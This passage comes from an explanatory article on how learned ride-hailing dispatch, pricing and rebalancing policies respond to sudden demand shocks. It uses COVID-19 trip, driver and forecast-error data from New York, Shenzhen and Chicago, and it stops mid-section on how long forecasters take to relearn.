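# Learned Decision Policies under Sudden Demand Shocks: How They Respond and Why They Can Fail to Re-equilibrate

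## How learned dispatch works and what can shift

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi connect passengers with drivers through an app. Software makes most of the minute-to-minute decisions, such as what fare to quote, which driver to send and where idle drivers should wait. Much of that software now relies on learned decision policies. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and engineers fit a learned policy to records of past operation. Taxi fleets and similar services also use learned policies.

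Those records may describe a market that no longer exists by the time the policy acts. A demand shock is a large, fast change in how many requests arrive, or in where and when they arrive. The best-known example is the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an account from inside Lyft. Rider demand fell sharply, while many drivers stayed on for some weeks before their numbers fell too. Over the next two years, riders and drivers returned at different speeds in different places. A market re-equilibrates after such a shock when demand, supply and decisions settle into a stable balance that suits the new conditions. Whether a learned policy helps or hinders this depends on what it has learned and where it is used in the platform's system.

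### One request, from quote to training data

Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022) describe the steps of a ride in *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*. A would-be rider enters a destination, and the pricing module returns a quote, which the rider accepts or rejects. Driver pay usually rises roughly in proportion to the fare, so a higher quote turns some riders away and draws drivers in. An accepted quote becomes a request, and the matching module, which assigns available drivers or vehicles to requests, looks for a driver. If no suitable driver is free, the request waits, and the rider may give up. Once matched, the driver sets off. Either of them can still cancel during the pickup time, which is the time the driver needs to reach the rider. After the trip, the rider pays the fare and the driver is free again in a different location.

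Dispatch is hard because each match moves a vehicle, which changes which requests the fleet can serve half an hour later. The volume is also large, with DiDi matching tens of millions of requests a day, according to *Ride-Hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*.

Some drivers finish a trip where few people want rides, so platforms use rebalancing to move idle vehicles to places where they expect requests. For human drivers, this is mostly a suggestion, often with a payment attached. Rebalancing requires a forecast. Vehicles take time to cross a city, as Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, so the platform must decide where to send them before the demand appears. In their model, the platform has every vehicle's location but only partial information about demand, so it uses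 predictions from historical data. A wrong forecast causes empty driving and loses the requests the vehicle would have met had it stayed put.

Every trip also leaves a record of where it began and ended, how long it took and what it paid. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, an engineering article, explains why the company trains on idle spells as well as completed trips. A model trained only on completed trips has no data on places where drivers arrive and then sit idle. Uber therefore enters idle time as an event with zero reward, which lowers the estimated value of those places. The company retrains the model weekly. The new estimates shift matches towards some places and away from others, which changes the trips used in the next round of training.

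The request therefore becomes an input to later decisions, making the system a control loop of forecasting, pricing, matching, trips, rebalancing, logging and retraining. Its parts run at very different speeds. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a DiDi system that solved a new matching problem every two seconds and updated its estimates every ten. Uber retrains once a week. According to Lyft, drivers took weeks in 2020 to decide whether to stay with the platform. A shock affects all of these parts at once, but they finish adjusting at different times.

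### Matching in batches

Sending the nearest free driver as each request arrives can make total pickup time longer than necessary, as a small example from Azagirre and colleagues shows. Rider 1 requests a car at 6:00. Driver A is three minutes away and Driver B is two, so the platform sends B. At 6:01 Rider 2 requests a car, five minutes from B and ten from A. Only A is free, so the two pickups take twelve minutes in total. If the platform had waited and considered both requests together, it would have sent A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of eight minutes.

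Batch matching builds in this short wait. Every few seconds the platform collects all open requests and all available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and solves

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,a_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{j} a_{ij}\le 1\ \text{ for each rider } i,\qquad \sum_{i} a_{ij}\le 1\ \text{ for each driver } j.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ equals 1 if the platform sends driver $j$ to rider $i$ and 0 otherwise. The two constraints ensure that each rider and each driver is matched at most once. Shared rides need a more complicated version. The weight $w_{ij}$ scores the pair, and the solver picks the set of pairs with the largest total score.

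Standard algorithms solve this problem exactly, so the main design choice is how to set the weights. If the weights depend only on pickup time, the solver matches each batch without accounting for where the drivers will end up. Learned weights correct this by including an estimate of how much a driver's position is worth, while the solver still makes the assignment. *RideGym* (2026), a paper on a common software interface for ride-sharing research, traces this now usual approach to work by Xu and colleagues in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same approach at DiDi, where a conventional optimiser makes every match.

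### What a driver's position is worth

Reinforcement learning methods improve decisions through trial and feedback. They usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker faces a series of situations, acts in each, and collects rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the action taken.

Engineers usually model a single driver as the decision-maker, because the whole platform has an unmanageable number of possible joint assignments. In Lyft's version, the *state* is the driver's place and time, together with the balance of riders and drivers nearby. The *action* is to serve a particular request or stay idle. The *reward* is what the driver earns from that action, which is zero for idling. The next state is the destination of the trip, or wherever the idle driver is a few seconds later. A *policy*,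 written $\pi$, assigns an action to each state. Drivers do not pick freely from all open requests, so in practice the fleet's policy is the weights and the solver together.

The *value function* gives the expected future earnings of a driver who is free in a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later money count for less. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate it with two drivers who log on in Oakland, California, at 7 am. One goes on to earn \$300 before stopping and the other \$150. If these two are typical, the value of being free in Oakland at 7 am is \$225.

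Nobody has to wait until the end of the day to improve the estimate. After each trip from state $s$ to state $s'$ that lasts $d$ and pays $r$, the system can apply

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets compares the trip's payment plus the destination's value with the previous estimate of the starting point's value. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each new observation closes, and so how quickly old estimates are replaced.

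The same bracket can serve as the matching weight, as it does in DiDi's V1D3 system, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) present in *Value Function is All You Need*. Suppose a driver is free downtown, where the value is \$200, and two requests are open. One pays \$30 and ends in a suburb with a value of \$165. The other pays \$18 and ends in a district with a value of \$195. Without discounting, the first scores 30 + 165 − 200 = −5 and the second 18 + 195 − 200 = 13, so the weights favour the cheaper trip. If the suburb's value had been estimated at \$190, the first request would have scored 20 and ranked higher. Apart from the fares, all the inputs to these scores are estimates from past trips.

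Deployed systems include more in the weight than this. Lyft's formula includes the probability that the match ends in a cancellation. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues multiply the whole score by a completion probability, which a separate model estimates from historical data, and subtract a penalty for long pickups. They tuned the penalty weight for each city in a simulator. It rose from 0.22 to 0.55 over the day in the city with the highest cancellation rate in their set, but stayed below 0.005 in another city. Such settings reflect how riders in each city behaved at the time of tuning, so they can go out of date just as the value function can.

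The value of a place, $V^{\pi}$, is defined only under a particular policy $\pi$, and what one driver can earn there also depends on how many other drivers the policy sends. Qin and colleagues note that the usual method pools every driver's trips to learn one value function for all of them. This approximation is sensible while the fleet stays about the same size and follows about the same policy.

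In ordinary conditions, the learned estimates modestly improve a matcher that was already good. DiDi measured a gain of just over 1.3 per cent in driver income, and Uber measured a gain of 0.52 per cent in driver earnings. The loss could be larger than these gains when the estimates are badly wrong, because the solver maximises whatever weights it is given.

How long a wrong estimate lasts depends partly on how the system is trained. In offline training, engineers train it on a fixed set of past data and then use the result unchanged for some time, such as a week in an example from Azagirre and colleagues. In online learning, the system updates its estimates continuously while it operates, as Lyft's algorithm has done since 2021. Tang and colleagues compare the two. Offline training can draw on many complete driver histories, which capture recurring patterns such as the shift from morning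 rush to midday lull, but it handles irregular events poorly. Online learning picks up irregular events, but it overweights the recent past, needs many samples, and works less well where few drivers are active. A demand shock aggravates the weaknesses of both methods, because the stored data come from the old market and thinner traffic supplies fewer new observations.

### Four things that can shift

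*RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) observes that most dispatch methods treat the decision process as fixed, although fleet size, order volume, vehicle speeds and even the platform's goals vary in practice. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained under and those it now operates under. In the driver's decision process, a shock can leave the states and actions unchanged while changing the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards for doing so.

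Some of this happens daily and does little harm, because the same change appears in the training data. A large concert is harder: Tang and colleagues class it among the irregular events that offline training struggles to capture, though it at least ends the same night. After a shock like that of 2020, four different things may have moved, and may go on moving for months:

1. the volume of demand, or how many people want a ride;
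2. its spread over places and hours, which can change while the total stays the same, for instance when trips to offices give way to trips within suburbs;
3. the supply of drivers;
4. how people respond to prices and waits, including how readily riders accept a quote or cancel, and how readily drivers log on or accept a request.

A platform does not observe all four equally well. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) lists the data available to DiDi's system in Brazil when it decides whether to release or delay a possible match. These include the rider's wait so far, the trip's origin and destination, the driver's status and recent activity, the numbers of available drivers and open orders nearby, past supply and demand, and the estimated pickup and trip times.

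Request counts therefore show volume and spread fairly quickly, but only for people who still make requests. Someone who has stopped opening the app generates no data, and in a quiet district the counts are too small to distinguish a real change from chance. On the supply side, the platform records which drivers are online and where, but not how many others would log on if earnings improved.

Responses are the hardest to observe, because a platform records outcomes and has to infer the behaviour behind them. Liu and colleagues distinguish riders who cancel before a driver accepts, riders who cancel afterwards, drivers who do not respond, and drivers who accept and then cancel. Each is a person's reaction to a particular price and wait. If requests fall by a third at unchanged fares, fewer people may want to travel, or the same people may have become less willing to pay or to share a car with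 a stranger. The platform cannot tell which explanation is right from the request count alone, and they call for different prices. Qin and colleagues add that, as of 2022, learned pricing methods had seldom accounted for how drivers respond to pay.

A policy's response to a shock also depends on whether it uses the current conditions that the platform observes. The value function in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* depends on location alone, so a drop in citywide demand can change it only through many updates. An earlier DiDi network took current supply and demand as inputs, but Tang and colleagues found that approach difficult in practice because a network trained on historical data must generalise to live conditions that are often irregular. It would presumably be even harder to generalise to conditions unlike any in the historical data.

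### Three ways to fail

"Failing to re-equilibrate" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. Three failures need separate names.

1. *Slow adjustment.* The estimates and the market are moving towards a suitable balance, but too slowly. Losses build up on the way, and if conditions change again before the process ends, it may never arrive.
2. *A bad stable state.* The market has stopped moving, in a condition worse than another it could sustain. Wild goose chases are the standard example: long pickups use up drivers' time, which leaves fewer drivers free and makes pickups longer still.
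3. *A self-confirming estimate.* The policy holds a wrong estimate, and its own decisions produce only data that agree with it. If the value function rates a recovering district too low, the matcher steers drivers elsewhere, few trips start there, and retraining finds little reason to revise the rating.

Some delay is unavoidable, so the first failure is a matter of degree. In Lyft's experiments, most marketplace measures took two to three hours to stabilise after the company switched on its new matching policy, with no shock under way. The policy could move drivers only by giving them trips that riders had requested. Weekly retraining adds days to the delay, and waiting for drivers who have left to return adds more.

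In principle, the three cases differ in whether the market is still moving and whether the estimates are right. Under slow adjustment, the estimates are wrong but improving, so waiting or using a larger step size will help. In a bad stable state, the estimates may be accurate. A value function can correctly describe a congested, underserved market, and better learning alone will not change that market. With a self-confirming estimate, the estimate is wrong but the incoming data do not reveal the error, so the fix has to include evidence that the current policy would not collect. In a live market the three cases can overlap, and from the outside each can look like a district where, months after the shock, riders still wait too long and few drivers go.

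## The mobility shock of 2020: size, timing and unevenness

City travel fell within weeks in early 2020 and took years to recover. The shock had three phases. During the collapse, trips fell faster than the number of drivers. During the trough, riders and drivers were both few. During the recovery, which was uneven, riders were scarce in some months and vehicles in others. Cities went through these phases at different times. Shenzhen, in southern China, began to reopen on 10 February 2020, more than five weeks before New York closed its non-essential businesses.

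### Collapse: more drivers than the remaining trips could support

New York confirmed its first case on 1 March, and trips began to fall in the week of 15 March. By the start of April they were down 84 per cent, according to *COVID-19 Impact on the NYC For-Hire Industry*, a report by the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the city's taxis and ride-hailing services. Trips on the large app services, chiefly Uber and Lyft, fell 81 per cent, from nearly 750,000 a day in February to 144,000 in April. Trips in yellow taxis, which rely on street hails, fell 96 per cent over the same period, from 217,000 a day to 8,000.

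Lyft describes a similar fall in demand across North America. Azagirre and colleagues attribute it to people working from home, bars and restaurants closing, and fear of infection. Some people still needed rides to essential jobs or medical appointments. Driver numbers held up for the first weeks because drivers who relied on the app for their income tended to stay.

New York's figures fit this account. The Commission counted 108,880 drivers with at least one trip in March and 28,893 in April, but these monthly counts are too coarse to date the delay exactly, because someone who drove only on 1 March counts for the whole month. By the start of April, just 26 per cent of drivers were still working, and their weekly earnings had dropped by 49 per cent. Most of the drivers who stopped must therefore have done so within about three weeks of the first fall in trips.

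*Plunge and rebound of a taxi market through COVID-19 lockdown* (Zheng, Zhang and Nie, 2021) cites a Chicago study in which the stay-at-home order cut taxi trips by 95 per cent and working taxis by 85 per cent. On those figures, riders were so scarce in this phase that the taxis still on the road averaged about a third of their usual trips.

They studied Shenzhen, using GPS traces of every registered taxi from four separate weeks. The first week, in early January, is the normal baseline. The others fall at the peak of the local outbreak, just after the city began to reopen, and in mid-March, when about 73 per cent of workers had returned to their usual routine.

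| | 1–7 Jan | 27 Jan–2 Feb | 14–20 Feb | 16–22 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis on the road | 20,427 | 12,300 | 12,006 | 19,044 |
| Weekly hours per taxi | 109.0 | 45.6 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| Weekly trips per taxi | 234 | 66 | 60 | 117 |
| Working time with a passenger | 54% | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| Average search for a passenger (min) | 10.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Estimated rider wait, a downtown area (min) | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
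| Estimated rider wait, a suburban area (min) | 6.3 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 5.2 |

The rows on hours, trips, passenger time and search cover the 5,021 taxis that made at least ten trips in each of the four weeks. The hours are long because most Shenzhen taxis have two drivers.

Passenger trips across the whole fleet fell from 4.39 million in the first week to less than 15 per cent of that in the second. The second week coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which shuts much of the country down anyway, so the pandemic explains only part of the drop. The February week is better evidence of the pandemic's effect, because taxi trips were lower still even though the holiday was over and about 30 per cent of workers were back. By mid-March the roads were as congested as before the pandemic, but taxi trips remained about 55 per cent below normal. Some former passengers had probably started driving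 themselves.

### Trough: a small market with different trips

In Shenzhen in late January and February, taxis searched more than twice as long for each passenger, and passengers in the suburbs waited more than twice as long for a taxi. Both can happen in a thin market, where riders and drivers are so sparse that they are far from each other. Zheng and colleagues estimated the passenger waits from the density and speed of empty taxis, using coefficients from a 2019 study, so the estimates rely on the assumption that hailing a taxi worked as it had before the pandemic.

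The taxis that kept working cut their hours by more than half. By mid-March they were again working as long as before in the rush hours, but less at midday and at night. Zheng and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the 5,021 taxis by hours worked and share of time with a passenger. One group of 1,221 worked the longest hours throughout. Another 1,556 cut back sharply and then largely returned to their old hours, and 1,034 had never worked long hours. The remaining 1,210, about a quarter, cut back and had not returned to their old hours by mid-March. Zheng and colleagues suggest a lasting change of habit in this last group, though their data end only a month or so after the outbreak was under control.

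By June 2020, New York's ride-hailing app market had roughly rebalanced at about a third of its February volume. So many drivers had left that those still working for the apps earned \$1,026 a week, the same as in June 2019. Yellow taxi drivers earned \$813, down from \$1,292 a year earlier, so riders were still scarce for them.

The remaining trips were also distributed differently across the city and the week. Manley, Ross and Zhuang (2021), in *Changing Demand for New York Yellow Cabs during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared trips starting or ending in Manhattan between 9 March and 7 June 2020 with the same weeks of 2019. The total fell from 22.3 million to 1.9 million. Pickups in dense commercial zones fell from 25.7 to 17.6 per cent of the total, while those in denser residential zones rose from 15.1 to 19.2 per cent. Pickups shifted from the office and hotel districts in the south towards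 residential neighbourhoods further north and the main COVID-19 hospitals. Late-night trips from Thursday to Sunday made up a much smaller share of the total, and trips during weekday working hours made up a larger share.

These are changes in shares. Every major type of zone lost most of its trips, but the dense commercial zones kept about 6 per cent of theirs and the denser residential zones about 11 per cent. A forecast that predicted the citywide total perfectly but scaled every zone down by the same factor would have been about 46 per cent too high for the commercial zones and 21 per cent too low for the residential ones. The zone figures are approximate, because the public data give only broad taxi zones and Manley and colleagues assumed that pickups were spread evenly within each.

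Taxi trips in Shenzhen also fell more in the centre than in the suburbs. More than 70 per cent of people in the centre lived in zones where rush-hour trips in mid-March were still down by at least a quarter. In the suburbs, about 20 per cent lived in zones where these trips had risen above their January level.

Airport trips fell less than other suburban trips in Shenzhen, but more than other trips in New York. Around the turn of February, taxi trips from Shenzhen's airport and main railway station fell by less than half, while those from elsewhere in the suburbs fell by well over 80 per cent. Trips from the airport and station are long, and they helped raise the average suburban trip from 6.2 to 9.5 miles. In New York, areas with airports accounted for 4 per cent of pickups in 2019 but 1 per cent between March and June 2020. Holiday travel may explain some of the difference, but a rule learned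 in one city about which places keep their demand in a crisis would still have failed in the other.

### Recovery: the shortage changes sides

The Commission tracked New York's recovery in half-yearly reviews of whether to issue more vehicle licences. They include its *February 2021 FHV License Review Report and Determination* (FHV stands for for-hire vehicle) and the August 2021 and February 2022 editions. Together with the Commission's first report, they give this picture of the app services:

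| | Trips per day | Active vehicles | Daily trips per active vehicle | Average wait (min) | Weekly driver earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2020 | about 750,000 | 78,090 | 9.6 | – | – |
| Apr 2020 | about 144,000 | 22,527 | 6.4 | – | – |
| June 2020 | 251,696 | 30,131 | 8.4 | – | \$1,026 |
| Dec 2020 | about 385,000 | 51,534 | 7.5 | – | about \$840 |
| July 2021 | 484,692 | 58,350 | 8.3 | 6.6 | \$1,191 |
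| Jan 2022 | 475,833 | 66,855 | 7.1 | 4.8 | \$922 |

An active vehicle is one that made at least one app trip, so trips per vehicle is only a rough measure of how busy drivers were, though it rises and falls with their earnings.

Drivers returned faster than riders. Between July and December 2020, the number of drivers grew by 34 per cent while trips grew by 20 per cent, and drivers' average earnings fell by a quarter. The shortage of riders was worse for taxis. In October the Center for New York City Affairs (CNYCA, 2020) found that app drivers who had returned were making about as many trips per hour as before the pandemic, while yellow taxi drivers were making about 20 per cent fewer.

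By the spring of 2021, cities were reopening and Uber said it had more riders requesting trips than drivers to take them (Fox Business, *Uber announces $250M driver stimulus package amid post-COVID driver shortage*). Many drivers had stopped for fear of infection or because there were too few rides to make the work worthwhile (Marketplace, 2021). Lyft had made its own shortage worse by blocking new drivers from joining for months. The restriction made sense when riders were scarce, but within a year Lyft was offering \$800 to drivers who returned and \$2,000 to new ones in some cities (The Markup, *Uber and Lyft Experiment with Labor Practices Amid Driver Shortage*, 2021).

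New York's shortage looks mild on average. The mean wait rose from 5.9 minutes in February 2021 to 6.6 in July, and heavier traffic may explain some of that. In the central business district, where trips grew by about half over the same months, the mean wait rose from 4.9 to 6.1 minutes, while on Staten Island it fell. More than 30,000 licensed vehicles made no trips in July, so the city had enough licensed cars but too few people willing to drive them.

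The balance then shifted again, as the number of active vehicles grew by 13.8 per cent between August 2021 and January 2022 while new COVID-19 variants held growth in trips to 1.7 per cent. Waits fell by more than a quarter and drivers' earnings by 21 per cent. But in May 2022 weekly earnings reached \$1,364, the highest the Commission had recorded, according to its *August 2022 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*.

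Azagirre and colleagues use the term "mini shocks" for events such as new COVID-19 variants, government stimulus payments and petrol price rises. New York's figures show the effect of the variants, but Lyft does not measure the effects of the stimulus payments or price rises separately. Lyft says that the recovery varied between socioeconomic groups as well as places, and that vehicles were scarce for long periods. This experience led it to build its continuously learning matching system.

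Lyft's company-wide figures also show rider numbers growing faster than driver numbers. *Lyft slumps after Omicron weighs on ridership in Q4* (Bloomberg News, 2022) reports 18.7 million active riders in the last quarter of 2021, up 49 per cent from a year earlier but well below the 22.9 million of 2019. Active drivers grew by only 34 per cent over the same year, according to Statementdog's transcript of Lyft's earnings call. Revenue came closer than ridership to its 2019 level because the remaining riders took longer trips at higher fares. It was \$969.9 million for the quarter, compared with the \$1.01 billion that FreightWaves gives for late 2019 in *Lyft rider numbers remain depressed, revenue falls in Q4*.

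Shenzhen shows how intervention can push a recovering market into oversupply. On 12 March 2020, days before the last of the four weeks of GPS data, the city announced a bonus of 50 yuan a day for each driver who worked at least five hours or 100 kilometres. Taxis came back much faster than passengers. In most of the areas Zheng and colleagues examined, there were more empty taxis than before the pandemic, and estimated waits fell below their January level.

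Drivers might have overestimated demand, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the bonus itself affected working hours. A taxi with two drivers earned both bonuses after ten hours, so crews who wanted the money would rarely stop just short of that. In that week, unusually few taxis in the two hardest-working groups worked slightly under ten hours a day, a pattern that did not appear in the earlier weeks. The bonus therefore changed behaviour, but how much of the oversupply it caused is unknown. The scheme cost nearly 70 million yuan. Zheng and colleagues argue that the city should have paid for trips served in the morning rush and the suburbs, where demand was returning fastest, and reviewed the policy weekly.

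### How much came back

In June 2022 New York's app services made 84.7 per cent as many trips as in June 2019. By January 2023 they had reached 89.8 per cent of their January 2020 level, according to the Commission's *February 2023 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*, while smaller services such as liveries and black cars were at 52.2 per cent. The apps made 21.1 million trips in December 2024 and 22.1 million in December 2025, according to the Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination*. Both months exceeded the 20.6 million of January 2020, but the December 2025 total averages about 713,000 trips a day, still below the nearly 750,000 of February 2020.

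Yellow taxis settled at a smaller size, with about half as many trips in 2024 as in 2019, according to testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Industry recovery and trip volumes post-COVID* (2024). But drivers' hourly and monthly takings had passed their 2019 levels, with fewer drivers sharing the work and higher fares since 2022, as the regulator testified in citymeetings.nyc's *Current state of the yellow cab industry* (2025). Green taxis, which serve mainly the outer boroughs, never recovered. Only 522 were working in February 2026, fewer than in April 2020, according to the Staten Islander (2026). Their trips had been falling since a peak in 2015, and the pandemic hastened the decline.

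The distribution of trips across the city was still changing in January 2026, when app trips starting in Manhattan were down 6.1 per cent on a year earlier and those starting in every other borough were up between 7 and 10 per cent. Manhattan's new congestion charge may have contributed, but the Commission thinks a larger cause may be Uber's practice of forwarding requests to yellow taxis. Uber forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan requests in one month. The app companies' Manhattan total would probably have risen if they had served those trips themselves, so anyone counting only their completed trips would mistake growing demand for falling demand.

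## When the demand forecast is wrong

A miscount of demand like the one in Manhattan reaches the street through rebalancing, since idle vehicles go where the forecast puts the demand.

### From forecast to vehicle moves

Many rebalancing systems use *predict-then-optimise* control. A forecasting model estimates how many requests each zone will receive in the next few minutes or hours. An optimiser takes these estimates as given, sets a target number of idle vehicles for each zone, and finds the most efficient moves that meet the targets. *Regime-Calibrated Fleet Repositioning with a Spatial Queue-Regret Decomposition* (Kumar and Tiwari, 2026) describes a simple version. The target for zone $z$ is $I\hat p_z$, where $I$ is the number of idle vehicles in the fleet and $\hat p_z$ is the zone's forecast share of all requests. The optimiser then moves vehicles from zones above their targets to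 zones below them, with as little driving as possible.

A platform can also rebalance without a forecast. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), which tests rebalancing on simulated drivers, includes a reactive policy that offers drivers a move for each request the platform has just lost. Such a policy avoids errors from outdated forecasts, but it acts only after riders have gone unserved. Forecast-based rebalancing can act earlier. In a Chicago simulation of shared rides, *Predictive Vehicle Repositioning for On-Demand Ride-Pooling Services* (2023) reports that it nearly doubled the number of requests served, compared with no rebalancing.

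The price of acting earlier is that forecast errors become misplaced vehicles. Suppose a platform has 60 idle vehicles and three zones, and its forecast has two of the shares the wrong way round:

| | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast share of requests | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| True share of requests | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Vehicles placed | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Vehicles needed | 12 | 18 | 30 |
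| Surplus or shortage | +18 | 0 | −18 |

The plan misplaces 18 vehicles, or 30 per cent of the idle fleet, even if the forecast of total requests is exactly right. In general, the number misplaced is

$$\frac{I}{2}\sum_z \lvert \hat p_z-p_z\rvert ,$$

where $p_z$ is the true share. The sum counts each misplaced vehicle twice, once where it is surplus and once where it is missing, hence the half.

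If a forecast doubles the requests in every zone, a controller that plans from each zone's share of requests will still produce the same plan, because the shares do not change. Controllers that plan from request counts lack this protection. The anticipatory policy in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* chooses the moves with the highest expected profit, so an inflated forecast can make it pay for empty trips towards riders who will not appear.

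New York's shift in the spring of 2020 was milder than in this example, at least between broad types of zone. For every 60 vehicles, a plan based on the 2019 shares would have sent about five too many to Manhattan's dense commercial zones. Shifts within each type of zone would have added to the error.

The harm from a misplaced vehicle depends on distance. If zones A and C are five minutes apart, drivers in A can still serve riders in C with longer pickups, but if they are half an hour apart, many of those riders will give up. The harm also depends on where idle vehicles already are, because a forecast error matters only if it changes a repositioning decision. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning* that each move sets the starting position for the next decision, so a forecast error can still affect decisions after the forecast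 has been replaced.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the forecaster on the results of the decisions instead of on forecast error. On New York ride-hailing data, this produced 7.7 to 9.1 per cent more business benefit than training the same forecaster on squared forecast error. It even did better than giving the same policy the actual demand. Presumably the trained forecasts compensate for simplifications in the optimiser, which uses an approximate model of traffic and plans only a limited time ahead. But they did not test the method on a demand shock. A forecaster trained this way is fitted to both the old demand and the old pattern of idle vehicles, so a shock could make its forecasts worse by changing either one.

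### Pre-pandemic forecasters in lockdown

Researchers have since run forecasters trained on pre-pandemic data through the pandemic itself. The test closest to ride-hailing dispatch is in *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks* (2023). It used ride-hailing trips from 59 busy areas of Chicago, in 15-minute intervals. Training ended in mid-February 2020, and the models then ran unchanged on four separate fortnights. These are the results for one variant, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution does:

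| | 2–15 March | 16–29 March | 22 June–5 July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trips per area in 15 minutes | 23 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Average error, in trips | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Average error as a share of average trips | 25% | 167% | 54% | 47% |
| Width of the 95% prediction interval, in trips | 34 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Outcomes inside the interval | 96.5% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |

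The first row is calculated from the two error rows. The error in trips fell during lockdown because there were so few trips, so anyone who monitored only that measure would have thought the forecaster had improved. Relative to demand, the error rose more than sixfold. Other variants had lockdown errors between 133 and 198 per cent.

Some of that rise was unavoidable. If trips are independent, random variation falls only with the square root of volume, so percentage errors grow as trips become fewer. By this rough estimate, an equally good forecaster's error would have risen from 25 per cent to about 80 per cent in lockdown, then fallen to about 53 per cent in early summer and 42 per cent in October. The model's summer and autumn errors were close to these figures, so its avoidable error was largely confined to the first weeks.

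This may be because the model forecast demand from trips in the previous 90 minutes and at the same time a week earlier. In the first week of lockdown, the week-old figures still largely reflected the old demand pattern. By June both inputs reflected the new pattern, so the model could follow demand without retraining.

The prediction intervals contained 95 per cent of outcomes, as intended, almost throughout. During lockdown, however, they were about six times as wide as the average count, too wide to be much use to an optimiser. Some controllers use such uncertainty bounds to plan for demand that may be worse than forecast. *A Predictive Chance Constraint Rebalancing Approach to Mobility-on-Demand Services* (Jacobsen, Lindman and Kulcsár, 2022) proposes one such controller.

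In New York, much of the error was a persistent bias. Huang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Learning from Yesterday's Error*, trained forecasters on taxi trips from January to November 2019 and ran them on January to June 2020. Each model predicted the next hour's pickups and drop-offs in every zone from the previous six hours. One standard neural network was wrong by an average of 6.7 trips. A running correction reduced this to 3.9 without changing the network at all:

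$$\delta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\delta_t+(1-\alpha)\,e_t .$$

Here $e_t$ is the actual count minus the network's forecast for a given zone and hour on day $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the correction added to that day's forecast. The smoothing factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the correction changes.

With $\alpha=0$, the method adds yesterday's error to today's forecast. If the bias on three successive days is 10, 11 and 12 trips, the squared biases add up to 365 without correction. Once the correction is running, only the two daily changes of one trip remain, and their squares add up to 2. But yesterday's error also contains yesterday's random noise, which roughly doubles the noise in the squared error. This unsmoothed version did poorly in practice, and on Chicago bicycle data it was worse than no correction. Smoothing over more days reduces the noise but delays the response to a real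 change. Huang and colleagues therefore run several values of $\alpha$ side by side and give more weight to those that have recently worked best.

The correction helped less elsewhere. It reduced the average error for Chicago taxis from 1.39 to 1.19 trips. A foundation model, which is trained on data from many cities before it is applied to one, started with a smaller error for New York than the standard network, but the correction only reduced it from 5.8 to 5.3 trips. No version of the correction can help on the first day of a collapse, because the previous day's error comes from a normal day.

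Maps of the forecast errors for New York and Chicago taxis also show that neighbouring zones tended to have errors in the same direction. This helps with correction, since information from surrounding zones can be used to adjust the forecast for a zone with few trips. But it makes rebalancing harder, because when a whole district has too many vehicles, the nearest shortage is some distance away.

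Part of the trouble is that forecasters memorise places. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) compares two versions of one model, with and without a learned identity for each location. Both trained on 2019 data and then ran on the same dates in 2019 and 2020:

| Average error | With place identities, 2019 | With place identities, 2020 | Without, 2019 | Without, 2020 |
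|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich pedestrians, Oct–Dec | 27.9 | 38.5 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Chicago shared bicycles, Oct–Dec | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| New York traffic speeds, May | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |

In Zurich, the daily rhythm of walking stayed fairly stable, but its distribution over the city changed. Including location identities in the model made its forecasts clearly better in 2019 and slightly worse in 2020. In New York, the model without identities even improved in 2020, perhaps because emptier roads made speeds easier to predict. For Chicago's bicycles, the identities made almost no difference in 2020, so removing them doesn't help in every case.

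### How long relearning takes

In *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark*, Caicedo, González and colleagues (2023) compared forecasting models that were retrained every day with models that were not. They forecast daily passengers at 147 stations in Bogotá's bus system, up to a week ahead. They measured error as the arctangent of the percentage error, which stays finite even when a station has no passengers. On this scale, a forecast of twice the true number scores 0.79, and the best models scored 0.08 to 0.09 in stable times.

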